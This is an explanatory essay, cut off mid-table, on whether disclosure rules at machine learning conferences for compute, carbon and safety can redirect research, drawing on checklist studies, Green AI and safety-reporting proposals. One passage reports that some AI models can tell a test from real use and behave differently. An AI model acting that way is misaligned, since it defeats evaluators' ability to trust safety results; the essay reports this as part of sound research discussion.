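# Can reporting norms in machine learning papers redirect research toward safety?

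## What reporting requirements are and how they might change research

A reporting norm in machine learning is an expectation that research papers disclose something beyond their results, such as how much computation the experiments took, whether the code is public or what harm the method could do. The norm becomes a reporting requirement when a conference or journal makes the disclosure a condition of submission or publication. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example. In 2019, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) required everyone who submitted a paper to fill in a reproducibility checklist. Conferences have since added rules about computing hardware, social consequences and, most recently, authors' use of AI tools.

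Organizers adopt these rules mostly to make papers easier to check and compare. Some advocates also hope that researchers who have to report a cost or a hazard will start trying to reduce it, and that if enough do so, the field will end up working on different problems. A safety reporting rule would cost less than funding safety research directly. Whether it would work depends on what happens long after an author fills in the form. Completed forms may be inaccurate, and even accurate ones don't show that research has changed.

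### How a paper gets accepted

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, which select papers much as journals do in other sciences, but all at once and against a deadline. Authors upload an anonymous manuscript. The program chairs, who run the selection, desk-reject papers that break the submission rules, which means rejecting them without review. The remaining papers go to reviewers, most of them researchers who submit papers themselves. An area chair, usually someone more senior, oversees a batch of papers, reads the reviews and the authors' replies, leads a discussion and recommends a decision. Senior area chairs compare recommendations across batches, and the program chairs make the final decisions. At CVPR, the main computer vision conference, the 2026 round took about fourteen weeks from paper deadline to decisions.

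Submissions to the main track of NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The conference accepted 5,290 of the 2025 submissions, or 24.52%, with the help of 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR, 2026) reported similar figures in a retrospective, with 19,525 submissions, 779 desk rejections, 5,042 withdrawals and 5,355 acceptances. Its published acceptance rate of 27.4% is a share of all submissions. Among papers that were neither desk-rejected nor withdrawn, the rate was 39%. Reviewers wrote about four reviews each, so they had little time to check what authors had declared about their work.

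Reviewers also often disagree. In 2014 the NeurIPS program chairs gave a tenth of the submissions to two separate groups of reviewers. Pineau and colleagues recount that the groups disagreed on about a quarter of these papers overall, but on 57% of the papers on the accepted list. An author with a borderline paper therefore has little idea which fixes will matter, and good reason to fix anything that might annoy a reviewer.

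### Why acceptance and rank matter

Universities and companies that hire machine learning researchers look at where candidates have published, and a few conferences matter most. These conferences' submission limits suggest how strong the pressure to publish is. CVPR allows each author at most 25 submissions. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, allows 20, with no more than five as first author. Organizers probably set such high limits because some researchers were coming close to them. For 2027, CVPR also limits each researcher to one submission on which no author has an earlier paper at a listed venue. The rule is meant to secure enough qualified reviewers, but it also makes a first acceptance more valuable.

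Besides getting papers accepted, researchers have an incentive to rank high on leaderboards. A leaderboard is a public table that orders models or methods by their score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Pineau and colleagues describe beating the top benchmark score as a common goal in the field, and a high rank makes it easy to claim that a paper is important. CVPR tells its reviewers that failing to exceed the best existing accuracy is not by itself grounds for rejection, presumably because some reviewers had been treating it as such.

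A new disclosure has to compete with the criteria reviewers already use. NeurIPS reviewers rate a paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality, then give an overall score from 1 to 6. Neither safety nor compute use has its own scale, but both can still affect the overall score, because the two highest scores are for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations and the score descriptions also mention reproducibility. Reviewers decide how much weight to give these considerations.

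### Four forms of reporting rule

The mildest reporting norm is a recommendation. CVPR encourages authors to discuss their work's possible negative effects on society. It asks reviewers to count a meaningful discussion in a paper's favor and forbids them from rejecting a paper solely for lacking one.

Organizers can also make a form compulsory but not show it to reviewers, as CVPR did in 2026 with a form on computing hardware. The answers then can neither help nor hurt a paper's chances of acceptance, so authors need not fear that an honest answer will lead to rejection.

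A checklist that reviewers see can more directly affect whether a paper is accepted. Authors at NeurIPS answer a list of questions on reproducibility, transparency, ethics and social impact with yes, no or not applicable, and NeurIPS desk-rejects papers that lack the checklist. But it tells reviewers that a "no" is typically not a reason to reject, and that authors should be rewarded for being open about limitations and possible harms. ACL Rolling Review is somewhat stricter. Authors must support a "yes" by pointing to the section of the paper that contains the information, and must justify a "no". Those who systematically do neither face desk rejection. Since 2025, the association's conferences have printed the completed checklist with each accepted paper, as ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), so readers can see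 the answers too. Leniency toward a "no" protects candid authors, but it also leaves them with little reason to fix the problems they disclose, at least for the sake of acceptance.

The strongest form of reporting requirement makes the reported number part of the ranking. Suppose method A reaches 90% accuracy after 1,000 hours of computation and method B reaches 89% after 100. A leaderboard that ranks methods by accuracy puts A first, even if it also lists computing time. If the organizers instead count only results reached within 200 hours, A's result is excluded and B ranks first. Researchers who want the top place then have to work on efficiency, even if they don't care about energy use. A ranking could use a safety score in the same way, either as part of the total score or as a minimum that a model must reach to be listed.

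### What authors would report

Computational cost comes in several units, and authors do not always use the same one.

- A GPU-hour is one graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most machine learning computation, running for one hour.
- A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part.
- A kilowatt-hour is the electricity that a device drawing 1,000 watts uses in an hour.
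- CO2 equivalent is the amount of carbon dioxide that would warm the climate as much as a given mix of greenhouse gases, usually in kilograms or tonnes.

Converting one unit to another requires additional information. Eight GPUs running for a full day use 192 GPU-hours. If each chip performs 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, the job takes about 7 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws half a kilowatt, the job uses 96 kilowatt-hours. That produces about 38 kilograms of CO2 equivalent on a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, and about 5 kilograms on a grid that emits 0.05. A researcher could therefore cut the reported carbon footprint by a factor of eight by renting machines in a country with the cleaner grid, without changing the research.

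Loose wording in a rule makes comparison harder still. NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, from another computational linguistics conference, has an item for the average runtime of each model "or estimated energy cost". Two papers can comply fully, one by reporting hours and the other by reporting energy, and readers won't be able to tell which model used fewer resources.

Safety reporting is the disclosure of a model's or method's hazards, safety test results and safeguards. Conference rules already cover part of this. Under the NeurIPS code of ethics, authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct. Under a full requirement, an author who publishes a language model that is good at finding software flaws might also have to state that the model produced working attack code for 60 of 500 test requests, and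 that people must apply for access before downloading it. Unlike a count of GPU-hours, that figure means little unless readers know who chose the requests and how hard the testers tried.

### The steps from a requirement to different research

For a requirement to redirect research by the usual route, six things have to happen, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The conference asks. The text of the rule is enough to show this, along with its date and the penalty for ignoring it. Timing matters, though. ACL Rolling Review advises authors to read its checklist as early as possible, because some questions concern steps, such as ethics approval, that belong at the very start of a project. An author who first opens the form on the night of the deadline can describe the work but can no longer change it.

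2. Authors answer. Here the evidence is the share of papers that contain the information before and after the rule, preferably next to a similar conference without one, since habits also spread on their own. The count should be of actual content. An author can complete many forms by writing "not applicable" throughout.

3. The answers are accurate. This takes an outside check, for example of training logs, or a repeat of the safety test. ICLR's experience in 2026 shows how awkward such checks are. Authors had to disclose any use of large language models, and ICLR enforced the rule on papers largely by looking for a telltale by-product, references to publications that do not exist. The software raised many false alarms, so at least three people looked at every paper with flagged references before the chairs desk-rejected those with confirmed fabrications. An author who used a model, kept quiet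 about it and checked the bibliography would have passed. CVPR now desk-rejects any paper without a statement on such use, but a false statement that the authors used no AI tools also fills the space.

4. Reviewers or readers weigh the answer. It is tempting to compare acceptance rates for papers that answered "yes" and papers that answered "no". Pineau and colleagues did find higher acceptance with many of the "yes" answers on the 2019 checklist, but they warned that a paper's topic or the reviewers' expectations might explain it. Careful authors probably also write better papers. A cleaner test would show the answers to a random half of the reviewers and hide them from the rest. Given how often two groups of reviewers disagree about the same paper, it would need a lot of papers to detect a small effect.

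5. Authors optimize for what they report. If they do, the reported quantity should improve faster where the rule applies than where it does not. A falling trend on its own proves little, because chips become more efficient every year with or without a form. The improvement also has to come from the research. Moving a training run to a cleaner grid lowers the carbon figure, and picking an easier safety test raises the safety score.

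6. The field's mix of topics shifts. This calls for several years of data on what papers are about, again with a comparison to venues or subfields outside the rule. Topics move for many other reasons. The program chairs of NeurIPS describe language models becoming highly popular while people with backgrounds from statistical physics to psychology joined the field, and no reporting form brought that about. Counting keywords is risky too, since authors can add a paragraph on safety to a project they would have done anyway.

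Success early in this sequence is weak evidence of success in the later steps, because the later steps demand much more of researchers. Answering a few questions takes minutes, and skipping them can get a paper rejected. Changing one's research topic can mean giving up years of skill, data and code. Any rule with a serious penalty should therefore produce a response rate near 100%, whether or not it changes any research plans. Pineau and colleagues reported growing code submission and wide use of the checklist, but wrote that they had no conclusive evidence of an effect on the quality of the papers.

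A disclosure can also change research without reviewers acting on it. A researcher who adds up GPU-hours for a form may be startled by the total and plan the next project differently. A funder may read the published figures and offer money for methods that use less compute. So if reviewers ignore a disclosure, that counts against the idea that it redirects research, but it doesn't settle the matter, because one would still have to look at what the authors worked on next.

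## The case that required reporting redirects research

The fullest arguments that reporting can change what researchers work on come from a campaign about the energy and money spent on computing. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum estimated the emissions and financial cost of training several language models. They ran models for up to a day, measured the power draw, and extrapolated using the training times in the original papers. They added 58% for cooling and other data-center overhead, then converted the electricity to emissions at the US average rate. They estimated that training BERT, a Google language model from 2018, emitted about 650 kilograms of CO2 equivalent, which they compared to a flight across the United States. Their largest figure, 284 tonnes, was for an architecture search, in which a computer tries many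 model designs to find a good one. By their estimate, the search cost at least $150,000 in rented computing and raised the best English-to-German translation score by 0.1 points.

Strubell and colleagues rest their case for reporting more on a smaller example, a system for analyzing sentence structure that Strubell had built earlier and still had the logs for. A single training run took 120 GPU-hours and would have cost $52 to $175 in the cloud. The whole project took 4,789 training jobs over six months, almost 240,000 GPU-hours, which would have cost $103,000 to $350,000. Strubell's team wanted authors to report training time, computing resources, and how sensitive a model is to its hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. Readers could then judge whether a gain in accuracy was worth the computing it took. They could also notice when authors had tuned their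 own method for much longer than the older method they compared it with.

A month later, *Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) proposed that reviewers judge papers on efficiency as well as accuracy, and that each paper include a "price tag" that later researchers could try to beat. It used "Red AI" for research that improves accuracy by using huge amounts of computation, and "Green AI" for research that produces new results without increasing computation, and ideally while reducing it.

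To show how heavily the field favored accuracy, "Green AI" sampled 60 papers from ACL, NeurIPS and CVPR and recorded the main contribution each claimed. Accuracy was the target in 90% of the ACL papers, 80% of the NeurIPS papers and 75% of the CVPR papers. Only 10% of the ACL papers and 20% of the CVPR papers argued for a new efficiency result. The sample is small. If it was split evenly, one paper would move a conference's share by five points. The NeurIPS figure also hides some interest in efficiency, since 55% of the papers there included convergence rates or regret bounds, which describe mathematically how performance depends on the number of examples or steps. The count is still useful because it measures stated aims rather than completed reporting forms. If reporting redirects research, repeating the count some years later should find more papers about efficiency.

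### What a price tag would include

Schwartz and colleagues summarize the cost of a result R in one line:

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

E is the cost of processing one example, D is the size of the training dataset, and H is the number of hyperparameter experiments. Because the three factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the total, and halving all three cuts it to an eighth. Here is an invented case with two teams that reach the same accuracy:

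| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-seconds per example (E) | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Training examples (D) | 10 million | 10 million |
| GPU-hours for one run (E × D) | 28 | 14 |
| Experiments (H) | 50 | 200 |
| GPU-hours for the project | 1,389 | 2,778 |

Team B used twice as much computation as Team A to reach its result, but it looks twice as efficient if both teams report only the final run. A requirement that covers only the final run would therefore reward a team for moving computation into the search.

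The formula is rough because it leaves out repeated passes over the data and assumes every experiment uses the same amount of compute. For Strubell's project, it gives 4,789 jobs times 120 hours, or about 575,000 GPU-hours. That is 2.4 times the logged total, because many of the jobs were short and some crashed within minutes. Reporting compute accurately therefore requires a log of the actual runs.

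Logging energy use is tedious, and Henderson, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints*, suspected that this was part of the reason so few authors reported it. They built a tool that researchers switch on with three lines of code. It records the power draw of the processors and memory, calculates how much of it the experiment used rather than other jobs on the machine, and looks up the emissions of the local grid. A script then produces an online appendix and a short carbon statement for the paper.

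They also built a small leaderboard for reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. It shows each algorithm's average score on the Atari games Pong and Breakout next to the energy it used. No algorithm was the most efficient on both games. But on Pong, two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, performed similarly, and PPO used less energy. If each of 235 students in a class ran PPO five times on Pong instead of DQN, they would save 888 kilowatt-hours, about a month's electricity for an American home.

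### Competition and wrong numbers

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, gave two further reasons to publish emissions. They hoped publishing them would "foster competition on more than just model quality", and they thought outsiders' estimates were badly wrong.

Patterson and colleagues' main example was the architecture search. Most of them worked at Google, which had run the search, and they put its true emissions at 3.2 tonnes. Strubell and colleagues' estimate of 284 tonnes was 88 times too high. They had assumed older chips in an average data center, which explains a factor of about five. They had also assumed that Google searched on the full-size task, when it had used a small proxy task, which explains a factor of about 19. Later writers added to the error by confusing the one-time search with the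 training of the model it found, which emitted 2.4 kilograms. Patterson and colleagues don't blame Strubell, who had no access to the internal data. They argue that only the people who run an experiment can reliably report how much energy it used.

That is a strong argument for reporting as a way to get accurate numbers. The argument about competition has weaker support. Patterson and colleagues show that good choices cut the emissions of training a model of fixed quality 747-fold in four years. A better model design made training about four times faster, better chips cut energy use about 14-fold, a more efficient data center contributed a factor of 1.4, and cleaner electricity contributed the remaining factor of about nine. But hardly any papers reported emissions during that time, so something other than disclosure must have driven most of these savings.

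Chiu (2026) continues the campaign in *Position: Carbon Footprint Reporting Should Be Routine in Machine Learning Research*, arguing that a claim of efficiency is incomplete until authors say what the method is efficient at. Because 1,000 GPU-hours emit 6 kilograms of CO2 in Quebec and 195 in Australia, Chiu wants authors to report energy, emissions, the grid's carbon intensity, data-center overhead and location. Chiu presents this as a matter of "scientific completeness, not activism", and wants reviewers to object when authors claim efficiency without energy data. Conferences would start with optional fields, then publish aggregate statistics, and finally require full reports for large runs. Chiu hopes the plan will bear out the old management maxim that "what gets measured gets improved."

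Not everyone in the campaign wants reporting to be mandatory. Schwartz and colleagues raise the idea of requiring authors to plot accuracy against cost, but they call Green AI an option and say expensive research also contributes. Henderson and colleagues want carbon statements in all papers, but "only used for awareness", partly because some researchers can't choose a cleaner grid. McGinness, Pagendam and Offner (2026), in *Beyond State-of-the-Art*, go further and propose requiring every submission to state the total CO2 its experiments emitted.

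### How a published number might change behavior

These authors have several mechanisms in mind, and a rule could trigger one without the others.

Most arguments that a reporting requirement can redirect research rely on comparisons between papers. Once papers state the resources they used, a researcher can try to match the best accuracy with half as much, and reviewers can use the reported figure to verify and credit the result. This works only if researchers measure the same thing in the same way and someone rewards the best results. Leaderboards like Henderson's meet both conditions, but a free-text field on a form may not meet either.

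Embarrassment could change research even without competition among researchers. McGinness and colleagues compare required emissions reporting to a food diary. Researchers who must publish their emissions may do greener research, just as people who write down what they eat may improve their diet. Henderson and colleagues likewise expect awareness and social pressure to change behavior. They cite eco-labels on consumer products and the journal *Psychological Science*, where the share of articles reporting open data rose from 3% to 39% in the year after it introduced badges. Neither example is about researchers choosing a different topic.

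Another problem is that the reported emissions can be small. Henderson's team calculated that their own experiments emitted 8 kilograms of CO2 and did about 38 cents' worth of climate damage. McGinness and colleagues report 2.49 kilograms for theirs. An author who sees such a figure may well feel relieved rather than embarrassed. Embarrassment should work best on the few teams with enormous training runs, but they can also most easily publish outside conferences.

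A slower mechanism is habit. A doctoral student who has to account for energy in every submission may come to see it as part of doing an experiment properly, much as students now learn to keep a separate test set. Ten years later, that student may be an area chair who expects the same of others. Among the works discussed here, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) come closest to this argument in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, though they write about safety rather than energy. They expect good research to set precedents, so that safety concerns become normal and practices become standard. They don't show that a reporting form produces this effect, and a form could just as well teach students which phrases satisfy a checklist. Habit is also the hardest mechanism to test, because its effects would appear long after the rule was introduced and would be difficult to separate from those of other changes.

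Finally, reports can supply data for people outside the conference. Henderson and colleagues mention using it for cost-benefit analyses and estimates for the whole field. Strubell and colleagues had already used cost figures to argue for a government-funded computing center for academics. They calculated that buying the hardware for the sentence-analysis project would have cost $145,000, about half the price of renting it on demand. Such uses require accurate and fairly complete figures, whereas reporting can embarrass an author even if the estimate is off by half.

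### From energy to safety

The same reasoning applies to safety. If researchers had to publish how dangerous their models are, or how their methods affect safety, they could compare results, feel uncomfortable about bad results, and learn to think about hazards before starting a project. Regulators would also have more information.

Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the X-Risk Sheet, a voluntary form for researchers to fill out about their safety papers. Its 15 questions concern existential risk, meaning risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Eight of them are about the work's long-term impact. Researchers explain how the work is supposed to reduce existential risk, which hazards it affects directly, and which wider factors, such as safety culture or monitoring, it might improve. They also describe a future scenario in which the research could prevent a sudden, large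 loss of life, and tick boxes if, for example, the findings are fragile or the approach trades off against economic usefulness.

Six more questions cover whether the work also makes AI more capable in general. Authors have to explain how it improves safety more than capabilities and name a way it could speed up dangerous developments. They tick further boxes if it advances tasks that capability researchers already work on, or if it improves safety only as a by-product of better general performance. They can use the last question to add doubts and clarifications.

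Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the sheet for several published papers, including some of Hendrycks's own. One paper describes a method for detecting anomalies, which are inputs unlike anything in the training data. Asked how it might do harm, they answered that governments could use anomaly detection to entrench totalitarian rule. For another paper, on finding hidden triggers in neural networks, they noted that reliable detection could make armies more willing to trust AI weapons. In both answers, they made a real attempt to argue against their own side. But for a theoretical paper on why AI systems might seek power, they answered the same question with "N/A". If the sheet's designers skip that question, tired authors working to a deadline will too. The completed examples show how the sheet works, but they are not evidence of wider adoption.

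Besides the sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika want authors to measure both the safety goal and some indicator of general capability. Suppose a new training method raises a model's anomaly-detection score from 80 to 85. If its accuracy on ordinary images stays at 76%, the method has probably improved safety specifically. If that accuracy rises to 82%, the better safety score may only reflect a more capable model. Publishing both numbers would make it harder to pass off a capability gain as safety progress, a practice critics call safetywashing. This proposal is the closest parallel to Green AI's proposal to report accuracy and cost together, and it could redirect research similarly, by giving credit for improving one quantity without the other.

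They also give a reason to be careful about making reporting mandatory. Accidents in complex systems have many indirect causes, so a rule that made every author show how their paper would directly prevent a disaster would exclude useful work. It would probably also encourage authors to invent such connections.

Recent proposals put more weight on evidence for safety claims. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) want companies to test models before and after adding safeguards, because either result alone can mislead. A model that refuses dangerous requests may still be able to fulfill them, and someone who removes the safeguards could use that ability. But they address companies and governments, and the reports they want to make mandatory would go to approved government bodies rather than conference reviewers.

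*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, May 2026) proposes adding five questions to the NeurIPS checklist. Authors would first state whether their paper makes a safety claim about a highly capable general-purpose model, for instance that it falls below some threshold of danger. If so, they would explain how much of the evidence they can disclose, supply the test prompts and scoring rules, state exactly which version of the model they tested and under what conditions, and report the uncertainty in their numbers.

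Some of that material could help an attacker, so the plan has three levels of disclosure. Authors would normally publish everything. If publishing the evidence is too risky, a confidential panel would examine it. If even the panel can't see the evidence, authors could mention the result as background but couldn't use it to argue that the model is safe enough to release. The checklist would be introduced in the first year, a trial panel handling at most five papers in the second, and penalties up to desk rejection in the third. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect AI companies to accept the plan because they value the prestige of a peer-reviewed claim.

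The plan might well make safety claims more reliable, which is its stated purpose, but it is too narrow to redirect research. The rule applies only to papers that make a safety claim or report a test for certain dangerous abilities, such as autonomous cyberattack. An author who builds a more capable model, runs no such test and says nothing about safety has nothing extra to report. The rule therefore adds work only for people who study safety. Energy reporting rules avoid this problem when they apply to every paper. To shift the field's attention, a safety rule would have to cover capability papers as well.

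### Where the analogy is weak

Energy use can be measured in kilowatt-hours, but safety has no comparable unit. Campaigners for energy reporting have still disagreed about what to measure. Schwartz and colleagues preferred to count floating-point operations, because the count doesn't depend on the hardware. Henderson and colleagues found that this count explained nearly all the variation in energy use within one family of models, but only about 8% across different model designs. But researchers could resolve the disagreement by measuring the power. Patterson and colleagues could correct an 88-fold error because Google had records of what the search had used.

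If a team reports that its model refuses 94% of harmful requests, that figure depends on the requests and judges the team chose, and no meter can verify it. Some models can also tell a test from real use and behave differently, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, which Vishwarupe and colleagues cite. A graphics processor doesn't use less power because someone is measuring it. Comparison, the mechanism that most of the energy argument relies on, is therefore weakened the most when the argument is applied to safety. Embarrassment and habit might remain more effective because they depend less on exact numbers.

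Even a real improvement in the reported quantity may not bring the intended benefit. In *Position: Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives*, Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026) warn of a rebound effect in which people do more training runs as each one gets cheaper, so total energy use can rise. Similarly, Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss the objection that safety work may create a false sense of security and lead companies to release models sooner. A good score on a mandatory form could have the same effect.

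The biggest difference between efficiency and safety is that efficiency saves money. A lab that halves its computation also halves its computing bill, whether or not it reports the reduction. Patterson and colleagues suggest that budget limits may help explain why machine learning's share of Google's energy use held steady. Many academics also have an interest in Green AI because a conference that credits efficiency gives them a chance against companies with far more hardware. Schwartz and colleagues appeal to this interest when they promise a field open to "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop". Safety work does sometimes pay, since customers don't want a model that embarrasses them. But testing for rare or distant dangers takes time, and fixing them can make a model less useful.

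Supporters can answer that this is why safety needs a reporting rule, while efficiency might have improved without one. That is a good argument for doing something, but a weaker argument that disclosure will be enough. Researchers already have a motive to save energy, and a rule on energy only adds to it, while a rule on safety would often have to create the motive.

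## The case that disclosure changes little unless it affects acceptance or rank

Skeptics of reporting rules start from what gets a paper accepted. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), half from 2018 and 2019 and half from ten years earlier. The researchers read the main non-technical sections sentence by sentence and noted every quality presented as a merit. Performance came up in 96% of the papers, generalization to new data or tasks in 89% and novelty in 77%. Only 15% explained how the project served a social need, and 98% never mentioned that the work could do harm. Authors write to win over reviewers, so the merits they present are presumably the ones they expect reviewers to reward.

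All of these papers predate the first NeurIPS requirement for impact statements, in 2020, so they show what authors volunteer rather than how they respond to a rule. The efficiency figure is the most useful one for judging such a rule. Birhane and colleagues found that 84% of papers praised efficiency, but only a small minority of the ACL and CVPR papers sampled for "Green AI" argued for a new efficiency result. The first count covers any favorable mention, including of methods that need less data, while the second covers only a paper's main contributions. Authors often praise a method for being fast without having set out to make it fast. A safety rule could likewise lead authors to add remarks about safety without changing their goals.

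### What authors do with a form nobody grades

Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) explain in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* why authors would do the minimum on impact statements. A good statement takes time, and authors work against tight deadlines. If the statement hardly affects acceptance, they will spend that time on the rest of the paper.

Many authors seem to have reasoned this way in 2020. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, about three quarters of whom had submitted to NeurIPS that year. Most of those who submitted spent less than two hours on the broader impact statement, and more than 75% believed it played no part in the acceptance decision. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued having to think about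 consequences. The sample is small, and people with strong feelings were probably more likely to answer.

The doubters had some evidence. *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment* (2020), a post by the computer scientist Jessica Hullman, reports that about 9% of submissions had no statement and that the program chairs rejected none of them for that reason. ICML later went further by giving authors with little to say a ready-made statement that their work has many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here," according to Hullman's *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024).

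More recent evidence comes from EMNLP, one of the computational linguistics conferences that now publish authors' checklists. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analyzed the checklists of 3,214 papers accepted in 2025 and found that 53% of authors dismissed the question about potential risks. In the main track, authors gave no explanation, or one of at most ten words, for about 45% of the "no" answers that needed one. In 281 of the 1,809 main-track checklists, authors contradicted themselves, for example by saying they had not used or created any data, code or models and then saying they had documented them. All these papers were accepted, so none of these lapses kept a paper out.

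Some of these numbers probably overstate the problem. Word count is a crude test of an explanation. Jinnath and Zhao give the example "The artifacts are used with their original license", which is clear enough in only eight words. Some papers also carry no risk worth a paragraph. Still, authors answered "yes" less often to the question on risks, which every author has to answer, than to the questions on reproducibility. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a safety question would be among the easiest to dismiss.

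Reviewers can't easily catch this. To check a "yes", they have to read the section the authors cite for it. One checklist had more than 40 references to fewer than five sections. Some authors who said they had discussed risks pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical shortcomings. Jinnath and Zhao doubt that reviewers have time to follow up such references. Even a diligent reviewer can't tell from the form whether the authors ran the experiments as described or invented the results. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) makes this point about the NeurIPS checklist, which it says "verifies intention, not execution".

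Making disclosures count toward acceptance or rank gives authors a reason to leave out the worst hazards, and the larger the penalty, the stronger the reason. In 2020, NeurIPS reviewers could flag a paper for ethics review, and a frank impact statement could prompt them to do so. As Hullman pointed out in a 2020 post, an author who knew of a hazard that reviewers would probably miss was therefore slightly safer not mentioning it. A rule can avoid this problem only if someone other than the author can check the answer.

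### Objections of principle

Other critics would object to a requirement even if authors took it seriously, partly because of the burden. Spending two hours on a form for each paper submitted to NeurIPS in 2025 would have taken about 43,000 hours in total, or roughly 24 years of full-time work, though two hours is little next to the months of research behind a single paper. The burden becomes serious when a rule calls for new experiments. A company with a testing team can run a safety evaluation routinely, while a doctoral student would have to learn how and find money for the computing. A demanding safety rule could therefore favor the largest labs, the opposite of what campaigners for energy reporting hoped to achieve.

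Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, objects that such rules police research. In The Spectator's *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (2020), he complained that even a paper on speeding up an algorithm now had to discuss social goods and evils. He worried more about the accompanying ethics review, which let NeurIPS reject sound work for creating or reinforcing "unfair bias". In Quillette's *Beating Back Cancel Culture* (2021), he described this as using "ideological litmus tests" to decide what gets published. He found it less controversial to reject papers whose primary purpose is harm.

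The review had little direct effect in its first year. Prunkl and colleagues report that ethics advisers assessed 13 of more than 9,000 submissions, and that the conference rejected four of those and conditionally accepted seven. These figures don't measure how many authors avoided a topic for fear of being flagged. A rule can be both empty paperwork and a threat to free inquiry if most authors ignore it and reviewers occasionally use it against an unpopular paper. Supporters of redirection also have difficulty answering Domingos's objection in full, because they do want to influence what people study. They have to argue that this influence is justified and that conference organizers are the right people to exercise it.

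Researchers may also lack the expertise to assess social consequences. Prunkl and colleagues compare asking computer scientists to do this with asking ethicists whether fairness can be implemented in a computationally feasible way. They describe an earlier experiment in which a British funder asked nanoscience researchers to list the environmental, health and societal risks of their proposals. Most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. In interviews, the applicants said that they lacked guidance and felt out of their depth. Those who dealt with larger impacts had brought in specialists from other fields. Reviewers would face the same difficulty. Review boards for research on human subjects have a much narrower job, yet studies have found that their decisions vary widely.

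Even sympathetic critics doubt that disclosure will do much without some reward or penalty. Hullman suggested in a 2024 post that authors discuss existing critical research on their topic rather than speculate about consequences themselves. One reader replied that authors would then copy the same few citations from paper to paper, whatever their quality. Prunkl and colleagues are more hopeful and propose training, outside experts, and prizes for the best statements, but they encourage conferences to make the statements part of peer review so that authors take them seriously.

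### What an accuracy ranking leaves out

Another group of critics accepts this diagnosis and wants to change the score that researchers compete on. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) treats a leaderboard as a buyer of models and compares its preferences with those of people who use language models in practice. A user's utility, the benefit they get from a model, depends on accuracy, running costs, speed, fairness and how well the model copes with unfamiliar input, while the leaderboard's utility depends only on the model's rank.

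A gain in accuracy has value on a leaderboard only if it moves the model past a competitor, whereas users benefit from any gain. The cost of running a model also doesn't affect its rank. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky imagine a task on which a simple method reaches 78% accuracy, an older neural network 81% and a large language model 92%. Some users would be happy with a light model at about 85%, but it would rank below the large language model.

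Suppose a large model costs $20,000 a year to run, a light one costs $2,000, and the large model is seven percentage points more accurate. A small company that values each point at $1,000 a year would pay an extra $18,000 for accuracy worth $7,000, so it should choose the light model. A bank that values each point at $5,000 a year would gain $35,000 for the same extra cost, so it should choose the large one. A ranking by accuracy puts the large model first, even though it is the wrong choice for the small company.

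Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that no ranking can suit everyone and that leaderboards should require developers to report size, speed and energy use, so that users can set their own weights and re-rank the models. This is still disclosure, but the figures would be comparable and a model couldn't be listed without them. Their own example suggests that publishing the numbers may not be enough. The leaderboard for SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, showed model size but didn't use it in the ranking, and most of the submitted models were very large. A single leaderboard without a comparison can't establish this, and some developers built smaller models anyway because users wanted them. DistilBERT, for instance, was 40% smaller than the original BERT and kept 97% of its language understanding.

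### Making wrong answers costly

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies the scoring argument to hallucination, a problem closer to safety. Language models hallucinate when they confidently state plausible falsehoods. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from abstaining, and guessing has the higher expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right.

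Kalai and colleagues propose to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold that the instructions state openly. If the model's probability of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Abstaining still scores zero, so answering pays only when this expression is positive. Multiplying it by 1 − t and simplifying leaves p − t, which means that the model should answer exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.)

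| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) |
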